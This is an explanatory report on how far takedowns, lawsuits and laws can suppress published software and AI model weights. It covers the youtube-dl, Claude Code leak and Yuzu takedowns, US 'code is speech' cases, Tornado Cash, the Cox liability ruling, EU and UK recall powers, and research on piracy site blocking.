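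Copyright owners normally have to list each fork they want removed. But if a project and its forks make up a network of more than 100 repositories, GitHub may disable all of them at once. The owner must swear that they have reviewed a representative number of the forks and believe that all or most of them infringe as much as the original. GitHub also publishes the notices it receives and leaves a link to the notice where the project used to be. Visitors can therefore see who objected and why, which makes these takedowns much more visible than a search engine's removal of a link.

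### youtube-dl and the "rolling cipher"

youtube-dl is a free program that saves videos from YouTube and many other sites. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents US record companies, sent GitHub a notice against it. The program contained no music, so this was not an ordinary copyright complaint. The RIAA's main argument was that youtube-dl broke the anti-circumvention rule by getting past a digital lock on YouTube, which it called a "rolling cipher". It also objected to a file of automated tests that referred to several copyrighted songs. GitHub took the project down.

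EFF replied for youtube-dl's maintainers, the volunteers who keep it working. Its letter, *Takedown of the youtube-dl Repository* (2020), explains how the supposed lock works. When someone opens certain videos, YouTube sends the browser a small program in JavaScript, a language every browser can run. The program calculates a number, which the browser includes in the address it uses to request the video. youtube-dl runs the same program and sends back the same number.

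EFF argued that this was not circumvention, because YouTube does not encrypt the video and gives the instructions to everyone who asks, whereas the keys for DVDs were secret. It compared the cipher to a door with the words for opening it written on the front in a foreign language.

Meanwhile, the takedown had done little to make youtube-dl hard to find. The project's own website still offered the code, as the Freedom of the Press Foundation pointed out at the time. Users also kept uploading it to GitHub again, and some attached it to the RIAA's published notice. ZDNet's *GitHub reinstates youtube-dl library after EFF intervention* reports that GitHub warned these users they could lose their accounts. A casual user who knew the program's name needed only to visit a different site, and there seem to be no figures on whether that extra step deterred anyone.

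GitHub restored youtube-dl on 16 November, just over three weeks after removing it. GitHub's *Standing up for developers* (2020) says new information showed that the program did not circumvent a lock. A maintainer had also replaced the references to copyrighted songs in the tests. GitHub had already restored one fork after its owner made changes in response to the notice.

GitHub then changed how it handles circumvention claims. Technical experts now check whether a project gets past the lock described in the notice, and lawyers check whether the claim goes beyond the law. If the answer is unclear, the project stays up. Even when a claim looks valid, GitHub contacts the project's owner before removing anything, and tries again if the owner doesn't reply. It also promised $1 million for a fund to defend developers against unwarranted claims. The review does not cover straightforward cases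 of software that generates or bypasses product licence keys, and GitHub has separate rules for exploit code.

The RIAA's notice therefore left rights holders with a harder process than before, but they kept using it. GitHub received 63 circumvention claims in 2020, 465 in 2024 and 645 in 2025. Part of this rise comes from a change to GitHub's form: TorrentFreak reports that GitHub added questions about circumvention in 2022, and more people then marked their claims as involving it. GitHub's *Developer policy update* attributes the 2025 record to a few very large takedowns. These figures count claims, so they don't show how many projects GitHub removed for circumvention.

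### What the courts have done since

The record companies had more success in Germany. Sony, Warner and Universal sued Uberspace, the company that hosted youtube-dl's website. In March 2023 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered Uberspace to stop hosting the site and held it liable for damages. The website went offline that August, according to TorrentFreak's *Youtube-dl Site Goes Offline as Hosting Provider Enforces Court-Ordered Ban*.

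Uberspace appealed and lost in November 2024. It had argued that anyone could save a video's soundtrack by opening the video in an ordinary browser, using the developer settings to filter the data for audio, and then copying and shortening an address. The appeal judges thought this was too complicated for the average user, so the cipher was "an effective measure" (heise online's *Hamburg Higher Regional Court*). On this view, a technical barrier can have legal protection even if it stops only casual users. The judges also decided that the program's lawful uses by journalists and activists didn't matter if people had mainly used it for circumvention. The Norwegian court that acquitted Johansen had taken the opposite approach to DeCSS.

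IFPI (2024), the recording industry's international trade body, called the German ruling "a powerful message" to hosts. Hosts may well heed it, because they have little reason to risk a fine for one customer. According to TorrentFreak's *Court Rejects Appeal of Youtube-dl Hosting Provider ‘Uberspace’*, Uberspace's owner warned that hosts would start dropping customers after a complaint without waiting for a court. But youtube-dl moved its website to GitHub.

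By then, most development had moved to yt-dlp, a fork launched in 2021. youtube-dl's old web address now redirects there. Van der Sar's *IFPI Wants Open Source YouTube Downloader yt-dlp on EU Piracy Watch List* reports that yt-dlp has more than 16,000 forks of its own and 190,000 stars, which are bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like. Only 31 projects on GitHub have more stars.

In the United States, the courts have not settled whether the cipher is a lock that section 1201 protects. Yout, a website for downloading YouTube videos, sued the RIAA in 2020 to establish that its service was legal. A district court dismissed the case in 2022, partly because YouTube has no download button. GitHub's *Yout amicus* (2023), a brief supporting Yout's appeal, argued that a video anyone can watch has no access lock to break. The appeal was still pending in May 2026, according to Chambers' *DMCA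 Section 1201 Claims* (2026).

Many of the new lawsuits accuse AI companies of downloading YouTube videos or music to train their models. Chambers counted more than 20 lawsuits over automated downloading from YouTube and other sites. In one, record companies accuse the music generator Udio of using yt-dlp. Judge Hellerstein let the claim proceed but said the court needed more facts about how YouTube's measures work (*Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). Another judge refused to dismiss a similar case against ByteDance, the owner of TikTok (Law360, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*).

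Udio argues that the cipher controls copying rather than access, so people may lawfully break it. If that defence succeeds, it will help companies that used yt-dlp more than the people who distribute it, because the ban on tools covers both copy and access controls. Critics such as McCarthy (2026), in *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"*, worry that the defence will fail. Almost every modern website uses changing addresses or other technical hurdles, and if courts treat these as access controls, a site could use federal law to enforce its preferences about how people view public material.

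None of these rulings has removed yt-dlp from GitHub. In September 2026, IFPI asked the European Commission to put yt-dlp on a piracy watch list and described it as "difficult to contain and/or remove". Van der Sar notes that IFPI identified four yt-dlp developers by their GitHub names but didn't ask for a takedown or other specific action against the software.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a source map in a release of Claude Code. A source map links the compressed code that a company ships to the readable code its programmers wrote, and this one allowed anyone to reconstruct about 512,000 lines of the program. Copies were on GitHub within hours. Anthropic withdrew the package and sent a takedown notice, as it had after a smaller leak the year before (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

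The notice listed one repository and nearly 100 forks, but GitHub removed some 8,100 repositories. It did so because Anthropic also stated that most of the forks infringed as much as the original, and the network was large enough for GitHub's bulk rule to apply. One of the lawful forks removed differed from Anthropic's own public repository only by an edit to a "skill", a set of instructions for the assistant.

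Anthropic's takedown effort unintentionally hit legitimate forks, which one of its engineers attributed to "a communication mistake" (Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*). After the company narrowed its request, it covered only about 1 per cent of the disabled repositories. The bulk takedown rule saves a copyright owner from inspecting thousands of forks, but it also makes a careless notice much more damaging.

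Developers whose code is removed by mistake can ask for it to be restored, but they may struggle to hold the sender of the notice responsible. In a case about online videos, a federal court in Massachusetts ruled that a copyright owner may send a notice based on a sincere belief that the material infringes, even if that belief is unreasonable. *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation will appeal.

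The takedown made direct copies of the leaked code harder to find on GitHub. People who looked elsewhere also faced some risk, since PiunikaWeb reported suspicious software packages that seemed to target developers trying to compile the leak. These obstacles probably deterred some curious programmers, but they could do much less to stop rival companies, which have an obvious reason to make the effort and need to read the code only once. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* suggested that rivals could compare the code with their own.

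### Can copyright stop a rewrite?

Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, to rewrite the core of Anthropic's Claude Code overnight, changing the programming language from TypeScript to Python. The stated aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown, according to a report quoted on Slashdot (2026). Jin published the result on GitHub as Claw-Code, and it quickly gained 100,000 stars.

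Copyright protects the way a programmer has written a program, but not the ideas in it or what it does, so someone who writes different code to do the same thing is usually free to publish it. But copyright owners also control adaptations of their work. A translation into another programming language, such as Python, could therefore infringe if it follows the original's structure and detail too closely, even if no line is identical.

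Programmers traditionally reduce this risk by splitting the work between two groups. One group studies the original and describes what it does, and the other writes a new program from that description without seeing the original. It is unclear how that separation would work with AI, because the same assistant could read the old code and write the new code.

Anthropic might also have to show that it owns a copyright in the code. Claude Code has reportedly written about 90 per cent of its own code, and US law does not protect work that a machine created on its own. Programmers who direct an AI tool closely enough may still count as authors, but it is uncertain how much direction they need to give. If Anthropic argued that a little direction is enough, Jin could try to use the same argument to claim authorship of the rewrite.

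Claw-Code's developers say independent audits found none of Anthropic's code in it. But *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* notes that nobody can settle the matter without comparing the two programs, and concludes that the position "remains legally untested". The project was still online at the end of April.

Rewriting even the core of such a large program would once have taken a team of skilled programmers much longer than a night. That delay gave the owner time to act before an alternative appeared, but AI assistants have made it much shorter. Even if Anthropic could eventually win in court, users could adopt the rewrite in the meantime.

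### Nintendo and Yuzu

Nintendo targeted Yuzu's developers as well as copies of its code. Yuzu was a free emulator that let people play Nintendo Switch games on a computer. In February 2024, Nintendo sued Tropic Haze, the company behind it, under the anti-circumvention rule. Nintendo encrypts Switch games, and Yuzu decrypted them using keys that users had to obtain themselves. Nintendo alleged in its complaint that people had illegally downloaded one *Zelda* game more than a million times before its official release.

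Tropic Haze settled in about a week. It agreed to pay $2.4 million, stop distributing Yuzu and give up its web address. Its developers also stopped work on Citra, an emulator for an older Nintendo console. No court held a trial on whether Yuzu was illegal.

Because Yuzu's code was public, other people could continue the project, and the first forks appeared within days. GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, removed one of them, Suyu, later in March after a takedown notice, and Suyu moved to its own server. That spring, after another notice from Nintendo, GitHub disabled 8,535 repositories containing Yuzu's code, more than a quarter of all the repositories it removed in 2024.

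In October 2024 the other main Switch emulator, Ryujinx, closed after Nintendo offered its lead developer an agreement to stop work and remove the project. Nintendo had now ended official development of both Yuzu and Ryujinx, which were written independently, but volunteers kept developing forks of each.

### Software that needs its maintainers

Pressure on maintainers can stop a tool from improving, even though existing copies still work. People who already had the emulator Yuzu could keep playing the games it supported, but an emulator needs fixes for new games. When the original developers leave, their successors must learn a large and difficult program while worrying that Nintendo might take legal action against them too.

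The effect of a takedown depends on how quickly existing copies stop working. A 1999 copy of DeCSS needed little maintenance because the studios couldn't easily change the encryption on DVDs. youtube-dl breaks much more easily because YouTube can change its site at any time, and a version that worked last month may then fail. In 2020 the Freedom of the Press Foundation worried that losing youtube-dl's development hub would endanger the project's future, even though the code was still available.

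A development hub holds bug reports, proposed fixes and discussions among developers. In 2020 GitHub promised to let the owners of projects removed for circumvention export this material where the law allows, which makes it easier to start again elsewhere. A hub also gives users one recognised place to get the latest version. Without it, a casual user has to work out which of thousands of forks still works and whether it is safe. IFPI seems to understand this, because in its complaint about yt-dlp it singles out GitHub as the main place to get updates.

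Pursuing maintainers works best when there are few of them and they have something to lose. Tropic Haze was a company that Nintendo could find and sue. yt-dlp has more contributors, and its founder has already handed the project over to others. IFPI's submission identifies the founder as lead maintainer from 2021 to 2024 and lists three current core maintainers. Closing the project would probably require deterring potential replacements as well as the current maintainers.

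Someone who badly wants a working downloader may spend hours looking for one, but a volunteer who maintains one for little or no money may stop after one letter from a lawyer. Users are then left with the version they have, unless they can repair it themselves or find someone willing to take over. AI assistants could make repairs easier, although rewriting a program once, as Jin did, doesn't show that anyone will keep repairing it for years.

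## How far does the law allow published code to be suppressed?

US courts accept that computer code can be speech, but they have usually upheld restrictions aimed at what a program does when someone runs it. A court can order one publisher to take a file down even if copies are widely available elsewhere, although one of the DVD industry's claims over DeCSS failed because the program had been widely copied. No US court appears to have decided whether an AI model's weights are speech.

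### How courts test a restriction on code

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech", and it limits the orders a judge can make in a private lawsuit. Someone who challenges a restriction on code first has to show that the amendment covers the code. But a court can decide that code is speech and still uphold the restriction.

The outcome usually depends on whether the restriction targets ideas or a subject. If it does, judges apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means available. Few laws survive this test. Otherwise, judges apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires only a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and a rule that doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

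Courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that stop someone from publishing in advance. Usually, people may publish and then pay damages if they broke the law. In 1979, however, a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

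### The encryption cases

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and posting the code online could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, which is the version people write and read. A computer has to translate source code into object code, a long string of ones and zeros, before running it.

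In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled two to one for Bernstein. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the appeals judge Krause (2026) reviews the panel's reasoning. The majority found that cryptographers used source code to express their ideas precisely and to check one another's work, so the licensing rule restricted their expression. It gave no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge considered encryption source code a tool for building something, even if academics also used it to explain what they had built.

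The *Bernstein* opinion, often cited as the origin of the idea that code is speech, lasted only a few months. The court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed its export rules, and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor, had challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. In 2000 another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. But it also decided that judges should consider what code does when they weigh a restriction, and it chose intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules could stand.

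Neither case therefore left a binding ruling that the government could not restrict encryption code. The researchers got much of what they wanted because the government changed its rules.

### Why "code is speech" did not save DeCSS

Eric Corley, the magazine publisher whom the film studios sued over DeCSS, lost the case even though the trial court accepted his argument that code is speech. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, Kaplan (2000) compared code to an assassination, which is still a killing even if it expresses a political view. He argued that if expression made code immune from regulation, the government could not restrict computer viruses either.

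The appeals court reached the same result with a calmer comparison. Newman (2001), in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley*, wrote that a recipe is speech even though the reader needs an oven, and that a program can also teach a programmer something. But a recipe has no effect until someone reads, understands and follows it, while a program can do its job after a single click by someone who understands none of it. DeCSS was thus both a communication and something like a skeleton key, and the government can ban skeleton keys even if some also carry a written message.

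Newman treated the anti-circumvention rule as content-neutral because it applied to DeCSS only for the program's ability to unlock DVDs, so he used intermediate scrutiny. He acknowledged that the law could instead punish people who unlocked films illegally. That alternative might have mattered under strict scrutiny, but intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive option. Corley also had not suggested a way to publish the readable part of the code without giving everyone a working program.

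The ban on links was a harder question. Kaplan worried that website owners would stop linking to other sites in case one contained DeCSS, and that readers would lose access to everything else on those sites. So he required clear and convincing evidence that the person responsible for a link knew the program was there, knew it was unlawful to offer it, and kept the link in order to spread the program. Corley's site had told readers they could get DeCSS by clicking, so the evidence against him easily met this standard.

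Corley argued that a court could not stop a newspaper from printing the addresses of shops that sold obscene books. Newman replied that the police can act against a shop before it sells many books, but a link makes a file available worldwide before anyone can intervene. The court had to either restrict some communication or tolerate some unlocking of films, and he thought Congress should make that choice.

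Kaplan accepted that DeCSS was widely available, but he expected his decision to warn other people that a court could act against them too. That warning is a reason to grant an injunction even when the file will remain easy to find. The copyright owner may still have to bring more lawsuits, because an injunction generally binds only the people in the lawsuit and those working with them. Owners of the other sites offering DeCSS could ignore the order until someone sued them, though they had more reason to worry about being sued.

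Later challenges to section 1201 have failed as well. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, wanted to publish a book on security research that included code for getting past digital locks, and Andrew Huang, an engineer, wanted to build and distribute a device for recording and altering digital video. In *Green v. Department of Justice*, the government conceded that Green's book would not break the law, so the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, concentrated on Huang. In 2022 it refused to suspend section 1201 for him because the section applied to what his code did. In 2024 the same court rejected a broader claim that section 1201 was unconstitutional because it obstructed too much fair use, meaning uses that copyright law allows without permission.

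### When wide copying did defeat a claim

The DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), which licensed the DVD encryption system, used trade secret law instead. It sued Andrew Bunner and other website owners in California, arguing that DeCSS contained secrets that Johansen had obtained improperly. The trial court ordered the defendants to remove the code while the case went on.

Hilden (2003), in *The California Supreme Court's Recent Decision On DeCSS, the DVD Encryption-Cracking Code*, explains why the state's highest court found that such an order could be constitutional. Trade-secret law protects secrets whatever their subject, so the judges considered the order neutral about ideas. They also decided that it was not a prior restraint, because Bunner had already posted the code. Hilden questions whether this distinction makes sense online, where someone can post a file, remove it and post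 it again within minutes. The distinction is still useful to anyone trying to contain published material, because it means courts will not automatically be as hostile to an order to remove something as to an order against first publication.

The California Supreme Court had only assumed that the DVD CCA would probably succeed on its trade-secret claim. It sent the case back to the lower court to check that assumption. In February 2004 that court threw out the order because so many people already had DeCSS when Bunner posted it that the DVD CCA could not show the information was still secret.

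Wide copying led to opposite results because the two laws protect different things. A trade secret loses its protection once enough people know it, so each new copy weakens the owner's case. The anti-circumvention rule bans supplying a tool, however many other people supply it. An AI company whose private weights leak might have a good trade-secret claim for a few days and a poor one a month later. A company that published its weights on purpose would have no trade-secret claim.

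### Gun files

Courts have recently considered code that can produce a weapon. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns and gun parts on a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general told the company to stop publishing the files for use by people in the state. The company took them off its website and for a few months sent them to customers on USB drives.

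That November, New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed or registered gun manufacturer. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal article, describes how Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the law. Defense Distributed resumed publishing online in 2020, but now screens visitors and refuses people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence. The law has therefore changed the behaviour of one identifiable publisher, but people in New Jersey can still look for a mirror that doesn't screen visitors.

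The case reached the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, after years of argument over whether it belonged there or in Texas. In February 2026 the court ruled unanimously against the company. In the opinion, Krause rejected the claim that all code is automatically speech. If the ability to communicate something were enough, Krause reasoned, robbing a bank would be protected, because it can teach someone how to rob one. Krause also rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music, because playing a score is always expressive, while code can carry out a task without expressing anything to anybody.

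The Third Circuit's test requires a judge to look at how someone is using the code, including its technical form, its purpose, what it conveys, and who is communicating with whom. The same program might count as speech when one researcher sends it to another to explain an idea, but not when a customer loads it straight into a machine. This test is more demanding than the approach in *Junger* because the person seeking protection has to show actual expression rather than the possibility of it.

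The Third Circuit left open whether gun files are speech, because Defense Distributed had not explained what each of its files did or which ones the New Jersey law covered. It had listed many kinds of file, including plain-text notes about gun laws, and had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add those details. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* correctly calls the ruling narrower than a decision that no gun design is protected. A publisher with better evidence could still win under the same test.

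The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, and in August the company asked the US Supreme Court to take it, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). In its petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers code simply because it communicates something, "without more", or only when there are further signs of expression. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reports that New Jersey had chosen not to reply, but the Supreme Court ordered it to do so by 26 October. A single justice can ask for a reply, so the order is only a weak sign that the Court will hear the case.

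The New Jersey law could survive even if the company wins. The Court could tell the lower courts to treat the files as speech and apply intermediate scrutiny, as judges did with DeCSS.

### Tornado Cash

Nobody, not even its developers, could take down the code at the centre of the Tornado Cash dispute. Tornado Cash pools cryptocurrency from many users and lets them withdraw it to new addresses, which hides where the money came from. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. The developers had deliberately given up the ability to change or delete the main contracts.

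In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which it accused of laundering money for North Korean hackers, among others. Americans could no longer legally use it. In response, GitHub removed the project's source code and suspended its developers' accounts. About five weeks later the Treasury explained that the sanctions still allowed people to copy the code and publish it for others to read, and GitHub restored the code.

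Six users of Tornado Cash challenged the Treasury's sanctions on it in *Van Loon v. Treasury*. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, an appeals court that covers Texas, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law let it block property, and the judges decided that smart contracts nobody can alter are not property, because nobody can own them or stop others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

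The court decided *Van Loon* on the wording of a sanctions law, not on free speech grounds, so Congress could overcome the decision by writing a broader law. The case still shows that old powers can be hard to apply to published software, because legislators usually granted them on the assumption that someone owns or controls the thing officials want to stop.

US prosecutors instead charged one of the developers, Roman Storm. The verdict form in *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, lists three charges: conspiring to launder money, to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, and to break sanctions law. In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting charge and could not agree on the others. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports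 that prosecutors want to retry him on those two charges, and that the judge has yet to rule on his request for an acquittal. The conviction carries up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a cryptocurrency advocacy group that supports him.

The charge against Storm concerned running a money-transmitting business, which someone who only publishes a program does not obviously do. The DeFi Education Fund therefore went too far when it warned the court that upholding the conviction would let the government prosecute any developer "whose code is later misused by third parties". But a volunteer developer may not want to rely on the distinction between publishing code and running a business, so the prosecution could discourage people from maintaining similar tools even if Storm eventually wins.

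In February 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to protect software developers from this kind of prosecution, Crypto Valley Journal reports.

### When is a host or internet provider liable?

A takedown notice works partly because the company that receives it fears a lawsuit. In March 2026 the Supreme Court made such lawsuits harder to win. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers who shared music illegally. The record companies had sent Cox more than 160,000 infringement notices, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion.

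Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* explains how much the ruling changed. For more than 50 years, appeals courts had held that a company could be liable if it knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. In 1984 the Supreme Court decided that Sony could sell video recorders because they had substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. In 2005 it ruled against Grokster, a file-sharing company, because there was evidence that Grokster wanted its users to infringe copyright, even though the company had no central index of files and could not control its software after distributing it.

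In the Cox case, seven justices decided that a provider is not liable merely because it knows about infringement and continues to provide its service. It is liable only if it encourages infringement through specific acts or offers a service tailored to it. A service counts as tailored if it is "not capable of substantial or commercially significant noninfringing uses", in the Court's words, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Internet access has other uses, and Cox had sent warnings and closed some accounts. The other two justices agreed that Cox was not liable, but objected that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability", according to Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026).

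Cox only carried data and had no files to delete, whereas GitHub and Hugging Face store the material. They can still use the safe harbour in section 512, but it only protects them from liability under other rules, since the DMCA does not itself make internet providers liable (Hayes and Dunn, *Knew It But Didn't Stop It*). A host that ignores a notice loses this protection, but the copyright owner must still prove that the host did something unlawful. *Cox* made it harder to prove this by showing that the host knew about the file.

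Hosts will probably keep complying with takedown notices for now. The Court did not rule on vicarious liability, which can apply when a company is able to control infringement and profits directly from it. Complying also takes little effort and preserves the safe harbour's protection, and a large host has little reason to go to court over one user's file. But a host that wants to keep something online now has a stronger legal position than it had in 2025.

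*Cox* also deals only with copyright. If the complaint is that people use an AI model for fraud or harassment, a US host has another defence in section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 does not protect hosts from federal criminal law, including the law on child abuse images. For most other kinds of misuse, a developer who asks a host to remove somebody's mirror relies on the host's own rules.

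### Are model weights speech?

One argument for treating weights as speech is that researchers publish them so that others can check their results, study how a model works and build on it, much as cryptographers published source code. The numbers mean nothing to most readers, but Newman wrote in *Corley* that how easily people can understand a work is irrelevant to whether it is speech. *Corley* also covered object code, which few people can read. Requiring government permission to publish weights would look a lot like the licensing rule in *Bernstein*.

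There is also a good case against treating a model's weights as speech. A programmer chooses each line of source code, whereas a training process sets the billions of numbers in a model. Specialists can learn something by analysing those numbers, but nobody reads them as an explanation of an idea. Most people who download a model want to run it, which looks like communication between a person and a machine under the Third Circuit's test. Krause's opinion compares purely functional code to an aeronautical chart, which other courts have treated as a product even though it is full of information.

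The closest decision so far concerned a chatbot's output rather than its weights. It came in May 2025, in a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used Character.AI. A federal judge in Florida declined to rule at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties later settled, so no appeal clarified the point.

A court that follows the Third Circuit might protect a laboratory that publishes weights with a research paper, but not a website that sells a ready-made tool for faking nude images, even if the underlying file is the same. That would hamper a developer trying to contain the file, because the research copy would work just as well for abuse.

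The purpose of a restriction may matter more than whether weights are speech. A court could treat a ban on models trained specifically to produce child abuse images much like the ban on DeCSS. It would probably apply strict scrutiny to a law against models that express certain political opinions. A law against any model that could help someone cause serious harm would be harder to classify, because the harm might come from information in the model's answers, and a plain-text explanation of the same information would normally have strong protection.

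Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to show that its rule served its interest. Judge Newman accepted that banning one website from posting DeCSS did so, though without any measure of how much copying the ban prevented. Another judge might ask for more evidence if thousands of people already had the model.

### Powers to withdraw or ban a model

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a published general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models since August 2026, although companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. There is no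 well-known case of the Commission ordering a recall.

The Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do this within hours, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot do it to other people's copies. The Commission's request also goes to the provider, and a volunteer who hosts an unchanged copy does not clearly count as a provider. The power could make a reluctant developer withdraw a model, which would help if most people got it from the official page, but it adds little when the developer already wants to withdraw the model.

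The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, targeted users and distributors as well as developers. It criminalised possessing, making, adapting or supplying a tool "made or adapted" to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Under this offence, someone who already has such a tool breaks the law by keeping it, and police can act without the cooperation of hosts in other countries. Enforcement is still difficult because police have to find the tool on a private computer. The offence also excludes ordinary image models that can be misused but were not made or adapted for abuse. It therefore applies mainly to derivative models trained for that purpose.

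No US law gives the government a general power to recall an AI model. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, but it exempted open-weight models, and the department announced in May that it would drop the rule. Congress can still restrict how software is distributed. In 2024 it passed a law that banned app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 under intermediate scrutiny. TikTok disappeared from US app stores for several weeks but stayed on phones that already had it.

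Most proposals to regulate advanced AI in the United States put duties on developers before or at release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from releasing an advanced model, including an open-source one, unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The bill would not give the government a way to retrieve weights already downloaded.

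A bill that Hawley introduced in January 2025 comes closer to covering public weights. It would ban imports of AI technology developed in China, and critics pointed out that this could make it a crime to download a model such as DeepSeek's. Congress has not passed the bill, and the import ban would not clearly apply to anyone who downloaded the model before the law took effect.

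## Do takedowns and site blocks reduce piracy?

Research on piracy provides the best measurements of how people react when something already public becomes harder to get. Closing a single pirate site has mostly sent its users to other pirate sites. Blocking dozens of sites at once, or deleting a very large store of pirated files, has led some people to pay instead. Legal viewing or sales mostly rose by between 3 and 15 per cent, and researchers rarely tracked these gains for more than a few months.

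Pirated films reach viewers through several kinds of site. Cyberlockers are file-hosting sites that store the films themselves. Link sites list the addresses of copies on cyberlockers, and torrent sites list small files that let users' computers fetch pieces of a film from one another. Neither link sites nor torrent sites store the films.

### Three rounds of blocking in Britain

In 2012 British courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which had 98 per cent of the market, to block The Pirate Bay, a torrent site with a reported 3.7 million UK users. The courts added 19 video sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The orders did not remove any films from the internet, and users could still get round the blocks with a VPN or find a site that was not on the list.

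Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied all three rounds using browsing records from a panel of people who let a research company monitor their computers. For the 2014 round, they had seven months of data on 24,620 people. The blocks applied to the whole country, so there was no unaffected comparison group. They instead compared people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who had seldom or never done so, since a block affects frequent visitors more.

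This is a version of difference-in-differences, which estimates an effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. If heavy and light users followed the same trend before a block, and heavy users then departed from it, the block is the likely reason. For 2012 and 2013, the company released only averages for ten groups of at least 200 people each, which makes those results less precise.

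Visits to the blocked sites fell by roughly 80 to 90 per cent in each round. But after the Pirate Bay block, the site's users visited other torrent sites and VPN services more often. The heaviest users had averaged 231 visits a month to The Pirate Bay, and their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 a month to 103. Visits to paid streaming services showed no lasting increase.

The later rounds had more effect. Among people who had used the blocked sites, visits to paid services rose by about 8 per cent after the 2013 round and by 7 to 12 per cent after the 2014 round. In 2014 these people also made fewer visits to pirate sites that were still open, but that decline had begun before the blocks, so Danaher and colleagues do not say how much of it the blocks caused.

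The increase of 7 to 12 per cent was small for any one person, amounting to one extra session on a paid service every four to six months. Across an estimated 5.8 million affected households in Great Britain, it added 0.9 to 1.5 million sessions a month. Danaher and colleagues also estimate that the 2014 blocks brought in 44,000 to 60,000 new subscribers, equal to 2 or 3 per cent of Netflix's UK growth over a year.

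The team worked at a Carnegie Mellon University research centre that receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, and says it had no outside oversight. The funding probably does not explain the contrast between the rounds, since a film-industry donor would hardly have wanted the team to find that the Pirate Bay block failed.

A harder problem is that other things changed between 2012 and 2014 besides the number of blocked sites. Netflix launched in the UK only four months before the Pirate Bay block, and by 2013 more people had an attractive paid service to move to. Earlier blocks also stayed in force, so each round added to the last. Going from 19 sites to 53 made little visible difference. Blocking many sites probably works better than blocking one, but the three rounds can't show how many is enough.

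### Fear or inconvenience?

A wave of blocks could reduce piracy by frightening people, who might think the authorities had become stricter, or simply by making piracy less convenient. Someone who loses one pirate site probably knows another, but after losing 19 they may have to find an unfamiliar site, learn how to use it and risk malware. Paying £7 a month for Netflix may then seem worthwhile.

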